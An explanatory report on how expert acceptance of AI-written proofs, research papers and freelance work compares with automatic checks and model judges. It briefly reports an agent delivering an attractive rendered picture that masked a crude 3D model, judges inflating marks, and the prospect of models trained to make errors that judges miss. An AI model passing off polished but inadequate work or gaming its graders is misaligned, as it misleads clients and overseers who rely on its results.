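ProofRank relies on models for almost all of its scoring, so Petrov and colleagues compared the results with human judgements. Three of the researchers and one outside expert judged pairs of proofs. Two people agreed fully if they preferred the same proof, and half if only one of them had a preference. By this measure, people agreed with each other 85% of the time on computational ease and 81% on cognitive simplicity. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the researchers about as often, at 82% and 85%.

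On conciseness, people agreed with each other only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. The compressibility ratio matched their choices 60% of the time, and picking the proof with fewer words matched them 42% of the time. The annotators explained that proofs were wordy in different ways and that it was hard to tell which parts were redundant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure of 3.5 therefore shows how much a model can cut, but readers may not find the proofs as wordy as it suggests.

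On most of the measures, neither a higher nor a lower score is always better. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a student needs the missing steps spelled out, and long calculations are tedious but often more rigorous. Adaptivity is the only measure on which a higher score is always better. So the ratings can't be turned into an acceptance rate, which would require people to say whether they could use a proof for a particular purpose. Petrov and colleagues also tested only competition problems, and they don't know how well the model graders would do on research mathematics.

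The reviewers' comments on proofs from the 2026 USA olympiad are a partial check on the ProofRank results. The reviewers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, because they were precise and divided the argument into claims and lemmas where this helped. They found GLM-5's proofs often wordy, with long, hard-to-follow paragraphs. Both remarks fit the ProofRank results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were the most compressible in the benchmark, but the reviewers said only that it tends to lead the reader through each intermediate step, which does not sound like a complaint.

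The reviewers also found Qwen3.5-397B's proofs too short and lacking important details, although ProofRank's figures suggest that more than half of their words are unnecessary. Both findings may be true. ProofRank leaves out incomplete proofs, which are probably the ones that annoyed the reviewers, and a proof can repeat itself in one place and skip a step in another.

### What mathematicians made of 722 manuscripts

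The largest test of whether experts can use model-written proofs began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which wrote the manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

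About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17.1% on MathArena's benchmark, because OpenAI published only results that its model claimed to have reached. Leech and colleagues add that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Further withdrawals could affect other papers too, because some build on each other. The paper on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and according to Leech and colleagues neither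 had been confirmed.

Many of the complaints were about the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* cites researchers who found nonsensical explanations and some results that others had already proved. OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes its commitment to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of future releases.

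These are the first reactions of people who chose to comment. Nobody seems to have had experts read a random sample, so the share of the manuscripts that a journal would accept is unknown.

The best-known result got a much warmer reception. The paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros that govern the primes all have real part exactly 1/2.) Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. The result is not typical, however. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722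 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that it did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure and that people edited the text for readability.

The value of an unreadable proof depends partly on what mathematicians want from it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and generalised its proof, and that posting hundreds of dense manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. Peter Woit writes in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that although mathematicians get credit for solving open problems, the solutions are a proxy for new understanding.

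This claim seems right about methods but too strong about theorems. Mathematicians can use a theorem without knowing its proof if they have good reason to think it is true. Leech and colleagues say that the zeta result has already made follow-up work possible, and four other papers in the release cite it.

People who read a proof closely can find results that it doesn't contain. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem of Paul Erdős by arranging n points in the plane so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs lie exactly one unit apart, for some fixed δ above zero. noze reports that OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it, and that Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

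Checking and digesting the 372 results in the October release would take one expert 31 years, even at only a month per result. The average result took about as much computation to produce as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

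## Research and professional projects judged as a whole

A program can run code or check a Lean proof, but it cannot decide whether a paper deserves publication or whether a client would accept a set of architectural drawings. Such work has no automatic pass rate to compare with expert judgement, so researchers cannot measure the gap directly. They can still measure how often experts accept the work and whether that share is rising.

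### Two research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

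One question was whether a persona, a stable pattern of behaviour in a language model, could be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about a table of data from examples supplied with the request. Its accuracy falls without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

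Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had graphics processors for experiments, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

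The TabPFN paper scored 1 and the personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments. It then argued that no signal from inside the model could beat methods that ignore the model's workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals don't show that all signals fail. He respected only one result, a simpler alarm that beat two published methods on artificially altered data. On real data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

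The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. He also found the text so hedged that he could hardly tell what the agent had done.

Neither agent seems to have failed for lack of resources, since both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They had a second model review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. More reasoning did help, however, since the drafts from trial runs with reasoning switched off were too poor to send to the reviewers.

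Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to see whether the choice of model or agent software explained the failures. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its use of a real dataset that had shifted over time was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

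Two rejections are little evidence. Even if experts accepted 78% of such papers, they would reject two out of two about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody included human papers to see how strict the reviewers were, whereas METR did include human patches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But the scores were well below borderline, and the logs show the same faults in every run.

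The engineering went better than expected. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. So a check that only asked whether the experiments ran and the results could be reproduced would presumably have passed both papers. (A page counter would have failed them, because both exceeded the nine-page limit.)

### Fourteen requirements

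A rejection doesn't show how close the work came to being acceptable. In a small experiment from 2026, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model had three attempts. In the 2018 experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, which they choose by tree search, exploring possible moves and replies. A small neural network, trained to recognise digits from only six pixels, then picks the winner.

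The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each attempt met. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed as a whole, while most attempts from GPT-5 onwards largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before GPT-5, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were judged only by complete success.

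The faults also became harder to see. GPT-4 built neither the neural network nor the debate correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo left the difficult parts as empty placeholders. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns. A move that helps one debater should count against the other, so without the minus sign the liar helps its opponent. The program still runs, though, and the network might even seem more accurate.

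Progress on a long list of requirements can stay hidden for the same reason as in the earlier calculation for five criteria. A model that meets each of 14 requirements with probability p meets them all with probability p¹⁴.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 | Chance of at least one complete success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% | 0.02% |
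| 80% | 11.2 | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% | 54% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% | 87% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% | 99.8% |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from meeting seven requirements to about 11, but someone who watched three attempts would probably still see all three fail. Meeting the next two requirements raises the chance of complete success from 4% to 49%. A user who only checks whether the output works would see no progress for years and then a sudden improvement.

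As before, these figures assume that failures are independent. An attempt with no working tree search presumably fails several requirements at once, which makes complete success more common than the table suggests. But a model might meet the same 13 requirements every time and always fail the 14th. It would average 93% and never succeed completely, although the formula predicts complete success 35% of the time at that average. The research papers may be closer to this second case, since the agents managed all the engineering but repeatedly showed poor judgement. A rising partial score is therefore a good sign only if the remaining requirements are improving too.

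The same caution applies to Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. The share of usable work could be much lower. If each task had five independent criteria and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all five on 12% of tasks. With 14 criteria, it would meet them all on 0.2%.

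The researcher behind the 14 requirements also argues that a task can look impossible to verify only because the attempts are poor. On this view, the attempts in 2023 were so far from correct that an automatic check would have given them nearly the same score. This seems right for a pass-or-fail check. RLVR often compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts, so the model learns nothing if they all score zero. A model that met each requirement half the time would meet all 14 about once in 16,000 attempts.

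The argument is weaker for the list itself. Scores on the 14 requirements had been rising since GPT-3.5, so a grader with the list could have told better attempts from worse ones in 2023. The evidence also comes from only one task, and the researcher who ran the experiment wrote the list. The method had been public since 2018, so a careful reader could take the requirements from the paper, and newer models may have seen more code based on the method.

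New research has no finished version from which to draw up a checklist of requirements. Nguyen and Africa could say what was wrong with the agents' papers after reading them. A checklist written beforehand could have covered a few of these points, such as testing on real data, but it is hard to see how it could have settled which findings would be interesting or when a failed idea deserved another attempt.

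### Freelance projects

Even for commercial work with a written brief, a list of requirements may not be enough to judge the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

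Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They switched to holistic evaluation, in which evaluators compare the AI's work with the brief and the professional's version. The work counts as a success if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and "a reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The share of successes is called the *automation rate*.

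At first, almost all the work failed. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Automatic checks could easily catch some of these faults, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Other failures are easy to miss. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to notice.

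The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The figure therefore shows little about how well evaluators agree on good work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex. The index also has no counterpart to METR's 68% for human patches, because it treats the professional's version as acceptable by definition.

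The automation rate has since risen quickly. The figures for November come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the index's leaderboard.

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
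| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

With 240 projects, the top score has a margin of error of about six points, so chance can't explain the rise. But the test setup changed along with the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more per token. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better software or more test-time compute.

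Fable 5's first published score was also provisional. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a score of 16.1% on 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models at the time.

Gradual improvement could explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. If a client's acceptance depended on 14 independent criteria, a model would only have to go from meeting each one 77% of the time to meeting it 94% of the time. Under the same assumption, the rise from 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 would require an improvement from 88% to 94%. The real number of criteria is unknown, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

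Mazeika and colleagues measured partial progress more directly by asking evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable. In October 2025, the highest and lowest automation rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, a difference of about four projects. The ratings from these comparisons imply that evaluators would favor the best agent's work over the worst agent's about 64% of the time. Newer models generally ranked higher, so progress was visible in the comparisons even though complete successes were too rare to show it.

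The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that take people longer. For example, a skilled professional can transcribe music quickly but the models still can't, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon like METR's would therefore make little sense here.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

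Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office and other professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the occupation ranked the model's work against a professional's without being told which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

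The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. In December 2025, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, put GPT-5.2 at 70.9%. He calls this a win rate, but Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard has separate figures with and without ties. If 70.9% includes ties, it is directly comparable with the 47.6%. If it excludes them, the improvement was larger than the difference between the two figures.

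Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. This rate is lower than the Remote Labor Index's but probably more informative, because wins and losses were both common.

Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. These experts rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic and about 48% as usable but not as good as the professional's. In the other 23% of cases, they preferred the model's version. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, so by this standard no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

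The same model completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference seems to come mainly from the tasks, since GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides with full instructions, while many of the index's freelance projects need video, 3D models or several files that have to match. Expert acceptance rates therefore depend heavily on the type of work, and a single figure for "professional work" would mean little.

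GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Workers often have to find out such details for themselves in real assignments. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

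GDPval also gives a rough estimate of how much time delegation could save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's work. If the expert redoes every task that the model doesn't win, using GPT-4o takes about 15% longer than working alone, and using GPT-5 takes about 11% less time. With a win rate of 70.9% and the same review time, the saving would be about 43%. These estimates ignore the harm from catastrophic mistakes, but they also treat all losing work as worthless, when about half of GPT-5's was usable.

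## How well models grade work that experts would otherwise read

An expert takes 109 minutes on average to review one piece of model-written work from GDPval. Researchers who want to score thousands of outputs therefore often use a model judge, which can grade a whole proof for well under a dollar. When grading whether a proof is correct, the best judges now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Judges are less reliable at awarding partial credit, and little evidence exists on whether they can predict which patches a maintainer would merge.

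### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task and the output to grade. For proofs, researchers often add a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step. The proof grader that Luong and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro receives all four. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tests a "blind" setting, in which the judge sees only the problem and the attempted solution. This is closer to refereeing new research, which has no reference solution yet.

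The judge may mark an output right or wrong, score it on a scale, or choose the better of two outputs. The choice ranks the two outputs, but both could still be unacceptable.

Some researchers combine several judges into a jury. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes one for the 2026 USA olympiad, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini first rewrote every proof in a standard format to reduce the effect of style on the marks. Each judge then marked the proof out of seven and could run code to check calculations. If the three marks were within two points of each other, the lowest counted, because model judges tend to be too generous. Otherwise, each judge received all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted.

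Taking the lowest of three judges' marks reduces false passes but adds false fails. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of bad proofs and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If their errors were independent, requiring all three to pass a proof would let through 0.8% of the bad proofs but reject 14% of the good ones. Real judges often miss the same errors, as they did with NVIDIA's two failed proofs at the 2026 IMO, so both effects are probably smaller.

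### Right or wrong

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs that experts had marked correct or incorrect. The table shows how often some of these judges agreed with the experts, based on either a single verdict or the majority of five.

| Judge | Single verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
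| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 scored no higher.

Two experts agreed with each other on 90.4% of proofs, which implies, as calculated earlier, that each is wrong on about 5%. If a judge is right with probability a, and its errors are independent of the experts', it should agree with their labels at a rate of

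0.95a + 0.05(1 − a).

GPT-5's 89.3% then implies that it was right about 94% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4% implies about 89%. GPT-5 thus made about as many errors as a human expert, and Gemini made roughly twice as many. By the same formula, a perfect judge would agree with the labels 95% of the time, so 90.4% is not a ceiling.

If judges and experts overlook the same subtle mistakes, the true accuracy of both is lower than measured. After the first few hundred proofs, the experts also saw a list of possible problems from o4-mini, but no verdict. This probably had little effect on the labels, because Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the experts agreed with o4-mini.

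An accuracy of 94% is less useful on hard problems. If a judge is right on 94% of both correct and incorrect proofs, and 36% of proofs are correct, then 90% of the proofs it passes are correct. If only 5% of proofs are correct, that share falls to 45%. So a judge that works well on ordinary olympiad problems could pass more incorrect proofs than correct ones on problems that models can rarely solve.

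o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate when judging their own proofs, though Qwen3-235B was not. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. These differences are imprecise because the test set is small, but the pattern is plausible, since a model that makes a mistake in a proof may well make it again when checking.

### Generous judges and distorted rankings

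The 2026 USA olympiad shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The table gives the score each judge awarded to three models' proofs.

| Author of the proofs | Human reviewers | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

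All the judges agreed that GPT-5.4's proofs were nearly perfect. On Claude's proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the same total as the human reviewers, Claude gave 12 points more, and Gemini 19 points more. If Gemini had been the only judge, GPT-5.4's lead over Claude would have been 29 points instead of 48.

Claude and Gemini each gave their own proofs at least 11 points too many, but most of this inflation seems to be general leniency, because they were about equally lenient with each other's proofs. Claude restored 22% of the marks that its own proofs had lost and 23% of those that Gemini's had lost. Gemini restored 44% on its own proofs and 36% on Claude's, a small difference for 24 solutions per model. General leniency has the largest effect on the weakest proofs because they have the most marks to restore.

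GPT-5.4's exact match with the reviewers probably overstates how well it grades. The jury's mark was the lowest that any judge gave, and GPT-5.4 was the strictest judge overall, so the jury's marks were close to GPT-5.4's. The reviewers then read the judges' explanations while checking the marks. They might have agreed with GPT-5.4 less often if they had marked the proofs independently.

Leniency doesn't change a ranking if it affects all models alike, but a judge can be accurate on average and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A proves 50% of problems and model B proves 54%. A judge that is wrong on a random 10% of each model's proofs would pass about 50% of A's and 53% of B's. Another judge might make no mistakes on B's proofs but wrongly pass 5% of A's attempts because of their confident style. It would pass 55% of A's proofs and 54% of B's, ranking A above B even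 though it makes fewer errors than the first judge.

*Beyond Benchmarks* treats a judge's lack of bias as more important than its accuracy for comparing models. Measuring the gap between automatic checks and expert judgement requires both, because the gap depends on the acceptance rate itself, not only on how models compare. A judge that is wrong on a random 10% of proofs would report an acceptance rate of 14% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and 82% for one whose true rate is 90%. An improvement of 85 percentage points would therefore appear as 68.

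Some model judges also mark university mathematics too generously. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 proofs by five models, on subjects from analysis to graph theory. Seven model judges then marked the same proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of them inflated the average score substantially: Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 0.18, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36.

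Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model from Meta, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least 70% of those they failed. A pass from this model is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct.

### Partial credit

Olympiad markers also have to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth. A common measure of agreement on such marks is *quadratic weighted kappa*,

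κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ proportional to (i − j)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one marker gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance, given how often each marker gives each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. Because the chance term depends on the spread of marks, kappa values from different sets of proofs are only roughly comparable.

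*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on two sets of model-written olympiad proofs. When the judge was given only the problem and the proof, its marks on the MathArena set were off by an average of 2.3 points out of seven, compared with 1.9 if every proof had simply been given the average mark. The judge almost never gave fewer than three points, even to proofs that deserved none. It still separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, so it could do well on a test of right or wrong but poorly on a test of partial credit.

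Mahdavi and colleagues then gave the judge a marking scheme tailored to each attempt. Their program groups known solutions by approach and picks the group most similar to the attempt. It breaks that group's approach into its main steps, divides the seven points among them, and marks the attempt against this scheme. The table shows the kappa for each method.

| What the judge used | MathArena proofs | IMO shortlist proofs |
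|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| A similar reference solution as well | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| A reference solution and a basic marking scheme | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| A reference solution and the best marking scheme | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement on the MathArena proofs came from the marking scheme. A judge can reject an incomplete proof by finding one gap, but awarding partial credit requires judging whether the approach could have worked and how much remained to be done. Dekoninck and colleagues found that adding a reference solution changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on right-or-wrong verdicts by less than three points in either direction.

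Ospanov and colleagues ran a harder test with more recent model judges. They started from correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and introduced subtle errors, each meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions and agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

Every model in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 in the blind setting, without either. With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 could easily be chance, but the drop to 0.53 is less likely to be. Some of the smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the extra material because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

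### Why the studies disagree

These results look much worse than those of Luong and colleagues, who report correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between their grader and human experts. Part of the difference comes from the measure. They compare total marks across a range of public models, and errors on individual proofs partly cancel in each total. A grader that gave every model ten points more than the experts did would also still have a correlation of 1. Luong and colleagues say that automatic graders can't yet fully replace experts, and they used human marks for all their main results.

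The proofs are also harder to grade in some tests than in others. Models' own attempts at olympiad problems mostly earn very low or very high marks, which are the easiest to tell apart. The solutions in Ospanov and colleagues' test are mostly correct but contain deliberate errors, so more of them are borderline. These errors may be harder to spot than the ones models usually make, which would make the test a poor guide to everyday grading. But models trained to score well with a judge might start making errors that judges miss, and the harder test would then be more relevant.

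Luong and colleagues also published IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with human marks, to make it harder for a judge to match the marks by guessing. The set has roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that always gave the same label would be right only about a quarter of the time.

The quality of the marking scheme matters too. For the 2026 USA olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the schemes from reference solutions, but the MathArena researchers had to revise most of them heavily. Some drafts rejected slight variations on valid approaches. Even after revision, small wording problems misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with the human reviewers. Accurate automatic marking therefore still took expert work, although one scheme can be used to mark any number of solutions to the same problem.

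However, a good marking scheme doesn't make every judge reliable. In *QEDBENCH*, several judges were far too generous even though experts had refined the criteria to match their own standards. Ospanov and colleagues gave models the same prompt and marking scheme, and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored work 0.7 points too low on average, with a kappa of 0.59, while Kimi K2.5 scored it 2.2 points too high, with a kappa of 0.20.

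The studies are largely compatible. A strong judge with a carefully edited marking scheme can give marks close to those of human graders on the proofs that models usually write. Weaker judges, or judges without a scheme, do considerably worse, especially on proofs that are nearly right.

### Do stronger judges agree better with experts?

In the Open Proof Corpus, newer and larger models were usually better at judging proofs. Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than Qwen3-8B's, and GPT-5's was six points higher than o3's. GPT-5 was also 7.5 points more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but judging the test set cost $118 with GPT-5 and less than $4 with Qwen3-235B.

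Training on expert labels can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on proofs from the corpus, which raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. The training and test proofs came from the same kinds of problems and the same proof-writing models, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. It was smaller in a separate test on different data, though the trained model still beat the original.

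A model that is good at writing proofs isn't necessarily good at grading them. On the 2026 USA olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs scored 27 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but Gemini graded both models' proofs more generously than Claude did. The two abilities may still be related, since GPT-5.4 was the best of the three at both.

More computation helps less if it only repeats the same judgement. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts from 85.4% to 88.1%. If its errors had been independent between attempts, agreement would have risen to about 97%. Some of the shortfall comes from wrong human labels, which voting cannot correct, but the judge must also have repeated many of its mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that averaging repeated marks did not consistently improve most of their methods.

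Ospanov and colleagues got more out of additional computation with a program that has the model write an argument for each possible mark from zero to seven and then rate how fair each argument is. The program uses further rounds to test the marks that look most promising or that it has tested least. With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 0.64 to 0.66. The program needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used to grade new research.

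None of these comparisons isolates the effect of longer thinking. Ospanov and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever they could, and the reasoning models in the Open Proof Corpus differ from GPT-4.1 in much besides how long they think.

### Judging more than correctness

Most proof graders are designed to assess only correctness. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that using a strong base model, giving it a marking scheme for each problem and combining several judgements all make grading more accurate, but it leaves readability, clarity and elegance to future work. The ProofRank results suggest that a model can judge how easy a proof is to follow about as consistently as people do. People hardly agreed with each other on conciseness, so there was no common standard for a model to match.

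Models that grade code often focus on whether it works. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes SWE-Judge, which combines direct grading, a comparison of what two patches do, and tests that the model writes. This combination could catch faults that a project's own tests miss, but a maintainer may still reject a working patch for its style or documentation.

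*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports a rare check of a code judge against human labels. A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same part of a program and someone has to combine the changes. The judge compares a model's solution with the developer's. On 292 labelled solutions, it accepted none that people had rejected, but it rejected about 35% of those that people had accepted.

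This judge was too strict, whereas most of the proof judges were too generous. Its acceptance rate is therefore a lower bound on the human rate, and one can correct for the difference if the judge's error rate stays the same on new code. For example, if the judge accepted 40% of solutions, people would accept about 62%. But the judge also accepted four of five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. An ordinary program can find such faults reliably, so it makes sense to run one before using a model to grade the code.

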